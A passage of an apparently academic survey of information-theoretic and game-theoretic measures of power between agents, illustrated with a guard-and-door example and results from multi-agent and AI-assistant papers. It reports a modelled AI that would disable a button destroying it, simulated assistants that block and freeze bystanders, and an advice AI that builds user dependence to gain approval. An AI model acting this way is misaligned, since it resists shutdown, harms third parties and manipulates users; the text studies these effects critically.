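The same thing happens to the couple when their wages are equal. The husband has more power than his wife if we assume a convention that he works full time, but they have equal power if we treat all the equilibria as equally likely. In the 2023 paper, Görlach and Motz acknowledge that any such extension has limits. In a standard model of legislators dividing a budget, every possible division can be an equilibrium unless we restrict the strategies they may use, and it is unclear what we could learn about anyone's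 bargaining power from such a large set.

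## Measuring influence as information passed between agents

Görlach and Motz's measure requires us to know what everyone wants and which equilibrium they will reach. If we know how B responds to A's actions, information theory lets us measure A's influence on B without knowing either agent's goals. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. We can adapt it to measure A's influence on B by keeping A's actions as the input and replacing the output with something about B.

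### What the other agent senses

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, use B's sensor readings as the output. Their *transfer empowerment* is

$$\mathfrak{E}^{A\to S_B} = \max_{p(x)} I(S^B_{t+n};X_t)$$

where X_t is what A does and S^B_{t+n} is what B senses n steps later. As in ordinary empowerment, the maximum is over how often A might take each action.

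They wanted robots to be responsive to people without having to understand spoken orders. A robot that keeps a human's transfer empowerment over it high will stay where the human can affect it and react to the human consistently, so the human could learn which gestures produce which reactions. In one simulation, the robot copied the human's movements whenever it could see them. The human had the most influence where the robot had a clear view but was not so close that a safety mechanism switched it off.

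A's actions can affect what B senses in two ways. A can change the world directly, as when A takes the guard's savings and the guard finds them gone. B can also react to what A did, and the reaction can change what B senses, as when the guard opens the door under threat and feels the draught. Transfer empowerment to B's sensors includes both.

### What the other agent does

To measure only influence on B's decisions, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, replace B's sensors with B's next action, Y:

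$$\mathfrak{E}^{A\to Y_B} = \max_{p(x)} I(Y^B_{t+1};X_t)$$

This measure is above zero only if B senses what A did and responds to it. If B can learn of A's action only by sensing it, A cannot pass more information to B's action than to the sensor readings B acts on.

The table gives both versions for the four cases, with A's empowerment over the door for comparison. These figures, and those below for guards and doors, are new calculations. The guard's sensor reading is what he notices before he responds. In the machine case, the lock takes the guard's place.

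| Case | Bits to the guard's next action | Bits to what the guard senses | A's empowerment over the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Machine | 0.92 (to the lock) | 1 (to the lock) | 0.92 |
| Second route | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Seizure | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the seizure case, A can determine whether the guard finds his savings gone, so A's influence on what the guard senses is 1 bit. The guard opens the door half the time whether or not his savings are gone, so A's influence on his action is 0. The two versions therefore separate power over someone's circumstances from power over his choice. In the second-route case, A's influence on the guard's action is still 0.92 bits, even though A can control the door without him. The guard's sensors receive 2 bits because he can distinguish four things A might do: threaten him, open the door, hold it shut or do nothing.

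The sensor version is a poor measure of power over circumstances because it counts anything B notices. When Dahl's teacher politely asks the student to read the book, the student hears the request but ignores it, so the teacher passes 1 bit to the student's sensors and none to his action. A could also pass 1 bit to the guard's sensors by choosing whether to wish him good morning, the same amount as by choosing whether to take his savings. To exclude the greeting, someone has to decide which of the guard's sensor readings matter.

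Like POWER, the action version has the same value for a son who always obeys as for one who always does the opposite. It also leaves out how much the guard would lose by refusing and how much A has to pay to influence him.

It also doesn't matter whether B wants to be influenced. Suppose the guard can't see visitors arriving and has asked A to ring a bell when one comes. If he opens the door with probability 0.99 when the bell rings and 0.01 when it doesn't, A has as much influence over his action as if A were threatening him.

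The measure is still 0 bits for a guard who anticipates A's wishes. Using A's goal as the input instead of A's action would raise it to 1 bit, but it would also be 1 bit for a hostile guard who does the opposite of what A wants.

### Possible and actual influence

In 2019, Natasha Jaques and co-authors proposed a related measure called *social influence*. According to Shah and colleagues, it rewards each learning agent for its causal effect on what other agents do, whether or not the effect benefits anyone. The reward is based on comparing the other agents' action probabilities with what they would have been if the agent had acted differently.

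Social influence is the mutual information between two agents' actions under their actual behaviour, while transfer empowerment is the highest mutual information that A could produce. The two can be far apart in the threat case:

| How often A threatens the guard | Social influence (bits) | Transfer empowerment to his action (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One time in ten | 0.41 | 0.92 |
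| Always | 0 | 0.92 |

Social influence is 0 if A always threatens the guard, for the same reason as with a lever that someone always pulls. In general, mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, so an agent that hardly varies its behaviour can have very little social influence.

In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes social influence awkward as a training reward. Once agents have found a good strategy, they usually do best to stick to it, but becoming predictable would lose them social influence. Transfer empowerment doesn't have this drawback, because an agent that always does the same thing can still have a partner who would respond if it did something else.

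Transfer empowerment also fits the ordinary meaning of power better than a measure of actual influence, which would leave out the legal power that Mill never meant to use. But possible influence is harder to observe. If A has never threatened the guard, there is no record of how the guard responds to threats, so anyone calculating the 0.92 bits has to get that information from another source.

### Training agents to respond to each other

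The measure of influence on another's action came from a practical problem in reinforcement learning. Agents that train together can learn to rely on how their partners usually behave instead of observing what those partners are doing now. Two robots might learn to avoid a collision by having one always go left and the other always go right, and then collide as soon as one switches sides.

Van der Heiden and colleagues' remedy was to add transfer empowerment to the agents' ordinary reward. In the 2022 version, each agent's responsiveness to all the others counts:

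$$\tilde r(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \mathfrak{E}^{-j\to j}(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here r is the task reward and −j means all agents except j. The method uses a hypothetical policy for the other agents, which may differ from their actual policy, and adjusts j's policy so that j's actions reveal more about the other agents' actions.

The 2022 experiments used a speaker that could send symbols and a listener that had to move to a target. Only the speaker knew which of several landmarks was the target. The easiest task had three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so the speaker could assign one symbol to each colour. The next had six unmarked landmarks and only five symbols, so the speaker probably did best to watch where the listener was and send updated directions such as "left" or "up". The hardest task added six obstacles and a penalty for hitting them. The paper reports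 that results from all three tasks support the hypothesis that transfer empowerment improves performance.

Van der Heiden and colleagues had also compared the method with social influence and two standard learning algorithms in earlier experiments. They reported faster learning and higher success rates in three tasks: a speaker guiding a listener, agents spreading out to cover separate landmarks, and simulated cars merging and overtaking. However, they tested transfer empowerment in the speaker task and *joint empowerment* in the landmark task. Joint empowerment is the channel capacity from all agents' actions together to the next state. It measures what the group can do as a single agent, so it doesn't show who has influence over whom.

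These experiments are evidence that responsiveness helps cooperating agents, not that transfer empowerment measures power. The speaker's transfer empowerment rises when the *listener* learns to pay attention, even if the speaker gains no way to reward or punish anyone. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not account for whether a reaction is good, and they rely on the task reward to select useful reactions.

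### Raising one agent's options and lowering another's

An agent can also affect how much another agent is able to do. *Coupled empowerment* includes this by combining an agent's own empowerment with someone else's. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used it to control an enemy character in a dungeon game. The character chooses the action a with the highest value of

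$$\alpha_{1}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{\text{own}}\mid a] + \alpha_{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{\text{player}}\mid a] + \alpha_{3}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathfrak{E}^{\text{own}\to\text{player}}\mid a]$$

The default weights were 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1, so the character tried to increase its own empowerment and reduce the player's. The third term, the character's transfer empowerment to the player's sensors, keeps the character where it can affect what the player perceives. Even if the character can't yet reduce the player's options, staying there makes it more likely to be able to later.

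The measure can miss injuries, because a wounded player can often move as well as before. An attack that halves the player's health might not change what the player can do over the next three steps, which is as far as the character looked ahead. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions fail more often as health declined, so that a player at half health could carry out an action only half the time. They note that a long enough look-ahead would make this unnecessary. The difficulty is the same as with the guard's savings, because a measure of options includes harm only if the harm takes options away.

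They tested the character in levels with hazards such as lava and arrow-shooting turrets. The same rule produced varied hostile behaviour as the levels and abilities changed, and different weights produced different kinds of villain. But the study was qualitative, and they chose the settings that differed most, so we can't infer from it how often the rule works well.

A positive weight on the player's empowerment makes the character a companion. Salge and Polani describe a scene in which a companion escaped its own death, rescued the player and then dealt with the remaining enemy. In another, the companion would not follow the player through a narrow corridor, where it would have had fewer options, until the designers added transfer empowerment. Companions also kept out of the player's line of fire, because they treated everything the player might do as equally likely, including shooting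 them. They were less likely to flee once they assumed that the player would not kill them. Coupled empowerment therefore also depends on a response rule, and a wrong assumption about how the player will act can lead a companion to treat a friendly player as a threat.

We can use the second term to measure how much A's actions reduce the guard's options. Suppose the guard can open the door or keep it shut. He can spend his evening in four ways if he has money, but in only one if he doesn't. Normally he has 2 × 4 = 8 possible results, or 3 bits. If A takes his money outright, the guard has two results left, or 1 bit. If A threatens to take the money unless the guard opens the door, the guard has four possible results if he opens the door and one if he refuses, for a total of five, or 2.32 bits.

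So the seizure reduces the guard's empowerment by 2 bits and the threat by only 0.68, although only the threat gives A control over the door. If we counted only the position of the door, the threat would not reduce his empowerment at all, since he can still refuse. A fall in B's empowerment is therefore a different quantity from A's influence on B's choice, and either can be large while the other is small.

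### When several agents act at once

We can calculate A's empowerment by treating the other agents as part of the environment, with fixed policies. But we can't calculate everyone's empowerment this way, because the calculation for each agent involves varying that agent's own actions.

Suppose a door opens only if A's switch matches the guard's. If the guard leaves his switch alone, A has 1 bit of empowerment over the door, which he achieves by setting his own switch at random. Likewise, the guard has 1 bit if A leaves his switch alone. But each agent's empowerment depends on the other not changing his switch. If both set their switches at random, neither has any control over the door, because however one agent sets his switch, the chance of a match is one half.

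Salge and Polani hold that control of a shared variable is a limited resource, so if one agent has full control, the other has none. This is true if "full control" means control regardless of what the other agent does, but not for ordinary empowerment, because each agent has 1 bit of empowerment over the door while both switches are at rest.

Shah and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by calculating everyone's empowerment together. The interference that each agent faces comes from a hypothetical distribution of the others' actions. In the simplest case, where each agent has one action that can vary in strength, an agent's empowerment is

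$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{interference} + \text{noise}}\right)$$

where the three quantities are the variances that the agent, the other agents and chance contribute to what it senses. For example, a signal of 15 and noise of 1 give 2 bits if there is no interference. Interference of 4 reduces this to 1 bit.

In a real system, an agent can push in many directions but has limited strength to divide among them. The best division depends on where other agents are causing interference, and their best choices depend on the agent's. Shah and colleagues solve this by letting each agent in turn find its best response to the rest, until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can increase its own empowerment by changing only its own hypothetical actions. To make the calculation practical, they approximate the system as linear around the path it would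 follow if nobody acted.

With the two switches, at least one agent must choose at random in any equilibrium of this kind, so the other has no control. Control is then scarce, as Salge and Polani thought. But there are several equilibria, including one where A has all the control, one where the guard has it all, and one where neither has any. Shah and colleagues cite conditions under which their method converges to a single equilibrium, but an all-or-nothing switch doesn't fit their linear model.

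This method measures each agent's control of its own future, but it also requires estimates of how each agent affects the others' futures, which we could use to calculate transfer empowerment. In the example above, the other agent contributes a variance of 4 to what the first agent senses, and everything else contributes 16. The other agent's transfer empowerment is therefore ½ log₂(1 + 4/16), or about 0.16 bits. Its interference reduces the first agent's control of its own future by a whole bit, so an agent can disrupt another's control more easily than it can take it over.

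#### What groups do

In Shah and colleagues' simulations, agents sometimes acted to increase their own empowerment and sometimes to increase another's. Two linked pendulums of similar strength could both get upright, though each then had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did. If one agent acted to increase the other's empowerment, the other could get upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

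In their flock, each bird tends to align with its neighbours. When the birds followed only this rule, their average empowerment fell steadily as they came to face the same way, because it became harder for each bird to change its own heading. Average empowerment stayed much higher when each bird also acted to maximise its own empowerment.

In another version, 99 birds acted to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained empowerment and flew in the opposite direction to the rest, who lined up with one another. Shah and colleagues interpret this as the group giving up its own freedom of direction for the leader's. But the others served the leader because the experimenters had told them to, and the leader gained freedom to differ from them, not an ability to steer them, so the result does not show that it had power over the group.

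### When help for one person hinders another

The pendulum example involved only a helper and its partner. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a third party in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. They simulated an assistant that tries to increase one person's empowerment while another person, the bystander, moves around the same grid. The assistant doesn't know what either person wants. Each person gets a reward for reaching a goal square, in some grids after touching a key. Both can stand on the goal at once, so neither needs the other to fail.

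Calculating empowerment exactly would be slow, so the assistant estimates it. It considers each move the user could make next, assumes everyone then moves at random, and measures how much knowing the user's first move helps predict where the user ends up. This is the mutual information between the first move and the final position when every first move is equally likely, so it can't be higher than the user's true empowerment. Yang and colleagues also tried three simpler goals for the assistant, such as increasing the number of positions the user could reach.

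In four example grids, all four kinds of assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment. In one grid, the assistant pushed a box and blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reason to do either. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

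In the fourth grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do this more and more often, although nobody had rewarded it for harming the bystander. Freezing presumably helped because the two people couldn't pass through each other, so a bystander moving at random made the user's position harder to control. If we treat other people as interference, we give an agent that maximises empowerment a reason to immobilise them.

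Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box into the position that blocked it. We can't infer from these results how common the problem would be elsewhere, because every version had the same walls, boxes and starting positions. The researchers designed the grid with a narrow hallway and a user trapped in a corner, and they say that disempowerment requires some kind of bottleneck.

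They also prove a sufficient condition for it. Suppose the assistant blocks the bystander η more times than some reference assistant would, and each time costs the bystander at least δ in long-run empowerment. If everything else the assistant does gives back no more than ε, the bystander ends up worse off whenever

$$\eta\,\delta > \varepsilon$$

This is sound, but it helps us record results more than predict them, because we would usually have to train the assistant to find out how often it blocks people.

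The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, an assistant with this objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly. Yang and colleagues had expected the objective to help the bystander less than it did, and they doubt that it is a good one for an assistant whose job is to help the user.

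I think part of the problem is that adding up bits gives a bit of the user's control the same weight as a bit of the bystander's, whatever each would do with it. In a hospital, for example, a nurse hurrying to a patient and a visitor stretching his legs might gain the same number of bits from a clear corridor.

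## Measuring power by what one agent can do to another's prospects

Unlike a sum of bits, POWER weighs outcomes by their value. So far we have used it to measure how well A could do, but we can also adapt the calculation to measure how much better or worse A could make things for the guard.

### Harm in a single step

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure one agent's power over another by how far the first could reduce the second's reward. They had teams of learning agents in mind. A team that works as an assembly line may produce more than agents working separately, but the whole team does worse if one agent breaks down, turns hostile or acquires new goals.

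The *adversarial power* of agent j over agent i in state s is

$$\text{power}(i,j\mid s,\pi) = \big(r+\mathbb{E}[U_i(s')]\big) - \min_{a_j}\big(r_{a_j}+\mathbb{E}[U_i(s'_{a_j})]\big)$$

Here π lists everyone's policies, r is i's next reward, and U_i(s′) is the total reward i expects after that. The first bracket is what i expects if everyone follows π. The second is what i expects if j takes the single action that is worst for i and everyone then goes back to π. U_i is the value of i's present policy, which may be lower than the value i could attain by acting optimally.

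In the threat case, suppose A is not currently threatening the guard. The guard opens the door one time in a hundred, so he expects to lose 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If A threatened him, he would expect to lose 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08. A's adversarial power over him is the difference, 2.06. In the seizure case, A could take his savings, a loss of 10. These figures, and those below for guards and doors, are new calculations.

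| Case | Dahl's M over the guard's choice | Adversarial power over the guard, if A now leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| Machine | 0.98 (over the lock) | None, as a lock has nothing to lose |
| Second route | 0.98 | 2.06 |
| Seizure | 0 | 10 |

The threat case scores higher than the seizure case on M but lower on adversarial power. Both rankings can be right, because M measures how much A can affect the guard's choice, while adversarial power measures how much A can affect his welfare. Adversarial power also distinguishes the guard from the lock, which no measure calculated from A's rewards alone could do.

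Adversarial power does not measure Harsanyi's strength of power, though. Raising the penalty for refusal from 10 to 1,000 raises adversarial power from 2.06 to 11.96, but only because the guard sometimes refuses by mistake. If the guard never erred, it would be 2 with either penalty. If A could also dismiss the guard without asking for anything, that would be the worst thing A could do to him. Adversarial power would then be 9.98 and would not depend on the door.

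Li and Dennis point out that an agent can have no power in this sense even though everything it does hurts someone. In their example, player 2 loses 10, 9 or 8 depending on his own move, whatever player 1 does. We could say that each of player 1's moves harms player 2, but Li and Dennis treat the harm as inevitable because player 1 can't choose to do less. This seems right if we are asking what player 1 controls. Asking whether player 2 would be better off without player 1 would require a different comparison.

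The dependence on π has the stranger consequence that a tyrant who always does his worst has no power over his subjects. If A has already taken the guard's savings and can do nothing worse, his adversarial power is 0. The measure also leaves out unused abilities to help. If A could pay the guard a bonus of 5 but doesn't, it adds nothing to his adversarial power. Once he starts paying it, his power rises by 5, because he could now stop. De Luca's measure, which compares what a player would do to help someone with what he would do to harm them, avoids both results.

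### Training agents to limit each other's power

Li and Dennis wanted a quantity that agents could learn to reduce, and did not claim to have found the best general definition of power. In a team of two, each agent i maximises

$$U_i^{\text{task}} - \lambda\sum_t \text{power}(i,j\mid s_t,\pi)$$

where λ sets how much reward the agent should give up to be less exposed to its partner. In one of their games, a player can choose a move that earns 3 but lets the opponent reduce this to 0, or a move that earns 2 whatever the opponent does. The risky move is worth 3 − 3λ, so the player should choose the safe one if λ is above 1/3.

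The penalty has to apply in every state, including those that arise only after something has gone wrong. If it applied only at the start, agents would have no reason to guard against a partner that had already failed once. They would go back to the assembly line just when they had evidence that it was unsafe.

Li and Dennis tested two ways of training agents with this objective. *Sample Based Power Regularization* (SBPR) makes the partner take its most harmful action with probability λ at each step of training, so that the agent learns to cope. *Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation* (PRIM) calculates the partner's power at every step and subtracts λ times that power from the agent's reward. PRIM needs a simulator that the program can rewind to find out what would have happened if the partner had acted differently.

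The main experiments used a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and a soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot that sits between them, and each has a private pot farther away. They make nine soups in the time allowed if one of them uses the shared pot, and eight if both use their private pots. But nobody can take an ingredient out of a pot, so the cook without the shared pot can ruin the other's soup by adding his own ingredient as he walks past. In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000.

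| Training | Kitchen: task reward | Kitchen: power over each cook | Explosion: task reward | Explosion: power over each cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 | 104.7 | 140,000 and 242,000 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 and 71 | 105.0 | 297,000 and 78,000 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

The figures are averages over five training runs, with λ = 0.25 in the kitchen and 0.0001 in the explosion version. Power is summed over all steps, so it can exceed the total reward if the partner has several chances to ruin the same soup.

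In the kitchen, PRIM cut each cook's exposure by about 60% but lowered the task reward by 10%. In the explosion version, only PRIM avoided very high power. SBPR left the cooks about as exposed as training on task reward alone did, presumably because the partner misbehaved only once in ten thousand steps, so the cooks rarely saw misbehavior they could learn from. Agents had identical rewards in both versions, so the experiments are evidence about making teams robust rather than about agents with conflicting goals.

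One step may also be too short to do harm. Suppose the guard keeps his savings in a box, and A has to pick up the key in one step and open the box in the next. If A's usual policy is to leave the box alone, A's adversarial power is 0 while the key is on the table, because he would return to that policy after picking it up. His power rises to 10 once he is holding the key.

Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, describe adversarial power as the loss from k hostile steps rather than one. But they set k to 1 in their experiments and list training adversaries for longer deviations as a remaining challenge. They also doubt that adding up what each opponent could do separately captures what a coalition could do.

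The main change was to include messages. An agent's power through a message is the value the recipient expects with the message it gets, minus the value it would expect with the most harmful one. In one experiment, three predators searched a small grid for their prey while exchanging messages. Predators trained without a penalty on this power always succeeded when they cooperated. They succeeded 84% of the time when the experimenters switched communication off, and never in a competitive setting with communication on. Predators trained with the penalty succeeded every time in all three conditions.

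### Counting the goals a person can reach

Measuring adversarial power requires knowing what the affected agent wants. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a measure that doesn't require this knowledge. They want AI systems to aim to increase people's power without having to guess anyone's goals. Their measure, *ICCEA power* ("informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power), is roughly the number of goals a person can reach, given what the person knows, how well they choose and how others behave.

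A goal here is an event, such as the guard's ending his shift with the door shut and his job intact. If V(s, g) is the probability that a person in state s would bring about event g if they were trying to, their ICCEA power is

$$W(s) = \log_2\sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can be certain of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is above 1 so that reliable control counts for more than unreliable control, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. With ζ = 2, a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, but with ζ = 1 it would also be worth 1 bit. W can be negative. If a coin toss decides whether the door opens and the guard can't affect it, he has −1 bit when ζ = 2.

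W is closely related to empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that W is at least as high as empowerment for a single choice by someone who never makes mistakes, with one goal per outcome and ζ = 1. In the threat case, A can get the door open or keep it shut, each with probability 0.99, so his own W over the door is log₂ 1.98, or 0.99 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.92. The two probabilities sum to 1 + |M|, as they did for graded reachability. With ζ = 2, W is 0.97.

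When people make mistakes, empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's measure favour different numbers of options. Suppose a person facing k options picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the person's power by Heitzig and Potham's measure is 0.86 bits with two options, 2.40 with nineteen and only 1.51 with a hundred, because a person facing a hundred options usually picks the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options by their measure is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is nineteen here, whereas an AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

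W also depends on what people believe about the AI. In the model, a person expects the AI to take the worst action that it has not ruled out in advance. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic psychology. Suppose the AI provides two buttons, one to open a door and one to shut it. If the buttons have no labels, the person can only guess and reaches either goal with probability 1/2, so W is −1 bit. If they have labels that the AI is bound to honour, W is 1 bit.

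A test of the idea used a small grid where a locked door kept a simulated human from most of the cells. The AI did not know which cell the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham use W as a quantity for an AI to increase, but we can also use it to measure the AI's power over a person, as the difference between the highest and lowest W that the AI's policies could produce. By this measure, an AI that can either lock someone in a cell or let them roam has more power over them than one that can only offer them a second door.

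#### More than one person

With several people, the AI needs a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive one from axioms. If I_h is person h's individual power, which has the same form as W, the power of the whole group is

$$P = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where ξ sets how averse the measure is to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a P of 0. If the AI took away one person's only choice, that person would contribute 2⁰ = 1 to the sum, and P would be below 0 however much power the other person gained. An AI with this objective would therefore not trap one bystander who had a single choice left in order to help a user who had 1 bit already. The assistants in *When Empowerment Disempowers* had no such restraint.

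The protection weakens as the number of beneficiaries grows. If two other people with 1 bit each could both rise above 2 bits, P would go up even though the first person had lost everything. Heitzig and Potham's result implies that protecting one person's last choice against any gain to a thousand others with 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 10.

They also work out how such an AI would treat people's control over it. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and a delay of one step reduces the value of a goal by 1%, the AI should ask for confirmation once before acting. This raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they intended from 0.89 to 0.96. The AI would usually leave a pause button working, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing that button would end its help to people for good. This follows from measuring power by the number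 of goals within reach, but people might reasonably want to keep the button that destroys the AI.

The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Heitzig and Potham say they did not study people's ability to affect other people's power, and they think studying it calls for both game theory and empirical work.

### Why counting goals misses threats

The guard example shows a problem with measuring power over people by the number of goals they can reach. Suppose the guard makes no mistakes and his shift can end in four ways, with the door open or shut and him employed or dismissed. The table gives his ICCEA power with ζ = 2.

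| What A does | Results the guard can bring about | W (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | Open and employed, or shut and employed | 1 |
| Threatens to dismiss him if the door stays shut | Open and employed, or shut and dismissed | 1 |
| Holds the door open himself | Open and employed | 0 |
| Dismisses guards who keep the door shut, but only half the time | Open and employed for certain; shut and employed, or shut and dismissed, with probability 1/2 each | 0.58 |

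The threat replaces "shut and employed" with "shut and dismissed", so the guard still has two attainable goals. If threatening him is all A can do, the range of W that A can produce is 0, and A appears to have no power over him. Holding the door open reduces W by 1 bit, yet the threat may well be worse from the guard's point of view.

The last row is more troubling. The guard has 0.58 bits when the employer is unpredictable, but 1 bit when the employer makes a binding promise to dismiss every disobedient guard. This happens for the same reason as with the labelled buttons. A threat is a conditional commitment, and W rises when a commitment makes the other party's behaviour more predictable, whatever the commitment is about.

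A different formula for adding up goals would not help. One of Heitzig and Potham's 2026 axioms, *neutrality*, requires a person's power to depend only on how many goals they can attain with each probability, and not on which goals those are. Both before and after the threat, the guard can attain exactly two of the four results for certain and the other two not at all. Every measure that satisfies neutrality therefore assigns him the same power in both situations.

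A threat reduces W if carrying it out would leave the guard with fewer options, for example by taking his savings. But a threat to humiliate or hurt him might leave all his options open and still be enough to make him obey.

We could drop neutrality and weight some goals more than others. The 2026 paper suggests something similar, in which an AI gradually learns which goals people are likely to have. If "shut and dismissed" has a tenth of the weight of "shut and employed", the threat reduces W from 1 bit to log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits. This seems a better description of what happened to the guard. However, someone has to know how much he minds being dismissed, and the main attraction of counting goals was that it avoided such judgements.

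The other remedy is to change how we model the guard's behaviour. Suppose we list only two goals, the door open and the door shut, and assume that a threatened guard always gives way, even when he wants the door shut. He then has no chance of keeping it shut, so the threat reduces W to 0, as holding the door would. The 2026 version allows this because it takes the model of human behaviour as given. But whether A's threat counts as power over the guard then depends on whether the modeller treats the fear of dismissal as one of the guard's reasons or as a limit on what he can do.

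### What a person can guarantee

Another way to detect the threat is to stop adding goals together. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines a person's power as the value they can *guarantee* for each utility function u they might have, whatever the AI does:

$$W_u = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}$$

Here π is the person's policy and σ is the AI's. The person has lost power if W_u has fallen for some utility functions and risen for none. Oberman connects this with the republican idea of freedom as non-domination, under which it matters what another party could do to you at will, even if they never do it.

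Under the definition, A's authority to dismiss the guard reduces what the guard can guarantee. If A had no such authority, a guard who wants to keep both the door shut and his job could guarantee both. He gains no other guarantee in return, since he can't guarantee being dismissed either when that is up to A. Measured by the guard's own losses, A's power to threaten him lowers his guarantee by 2, and A's power to take his savings lowers it by 10.

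These figures are the same as those for adversarial power over a guard who makes no mistakes, but they don't depend on what A is currently doing. The tyrant who has already done all the harm he can therefore keeps his power. Mill also keeps his, because his rights reduced what his wife could guarantee, even though he never meant to use them.

Like other worst-case measures, the definition has the drawback of counting harmful actions however unlikely they are. A passer-by who could push the guard down the stairs also lowers the guard's guarantee, so we have to decide which possible actions towards others should count.

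#### Power that grows with reliance

Oberman developed this definition to study an AI that can only give advice. Such a system may seem safe because people can always ignore it. In his model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes from one round to the next according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

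where η is how much the latest message encourages reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades.

ε is Dahl's amount of power under another name. If A advises a guard who would otherwise keep the door shut, the door opens with probability ε if A recommends opening it and 0 if he does not, so M is ε. Unlike the probabilities in the threat case, it is not fixed, because A can raise it by what he says.

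Oberman then asks when an AI that earns approval in each round would try to increase reliance. In his numerical example, a message that encourages dependence immediately lowers the AI's approval by 0.1 and raises ε from 0 to 0.01. The higher ε adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, because people who rely on the AI question it less. With a discount factor of 0.95, these gains total 0.097 over fourteen later rounds and 0.102 over fifteen. The AI therefore does best to give plain answers if conversations last fifteen rounds, but to start by building dependence if they last sixteen.

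Testing only at deployment whether people rely too much on the system gives no lasting protection, because the system's later messages can change ε. A permanent cap on ε limits how much of their guarantee people lose. In the example, resetting the conversation every fifteen rounds removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither the cap nor the resets undo harm already done, such as bad investments someone made on the AI's advice.

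These results are theorems about a model that Oberman calls a caricature and does not test on real users. The model also leaves out an important kind of influence, where someone uses the advice to work out their own plan. For example, a driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

### What a person's behaviour reveals

People who give way to threats or follow advice out of habit no longer show what they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a quantity that reflects this. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between a person's goal G and the sequence of states ξ that follows:

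$$\text{Rev} = I(G;\xi)$$

It is the number of bits that someone watching would learn, on average, about what the person was trying to do.

Suppose the guard is equally likely to want the door open or shut. If A leaves him alone, the door's position shows which he wanted, so revelation is 1 bit. If A threatens him and he always gives way, the door opens whatever he wanted, so revelation is 0. The threat lowers revelation because revelation depends on what the guard actually does, while W also counts the possible outcome in which he ends the shift dismissed.

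Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' main result is that revelation can't exceed the person's empowerment or fall below a minimum that rises with their individual power, as long as all three measures use the same goals and the same model of the person's behaviour. Even when empowerment is high, revelation may not be, and high revelation doesn't guarantee that anyone gets what they want.

They show the first gap with an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches that nobody cares about. Another robot freezes the switches but lets the person reach any of the goals.

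| What the robot allows | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Goals in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven useless switches | 9 | 0 | None |
| The four goals | 3.7 | 2 | All four |

An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches. W avoids this mistake only if the list of goals leaves out the position of the switches, so W also depends on someone's judgement of what people might care about.

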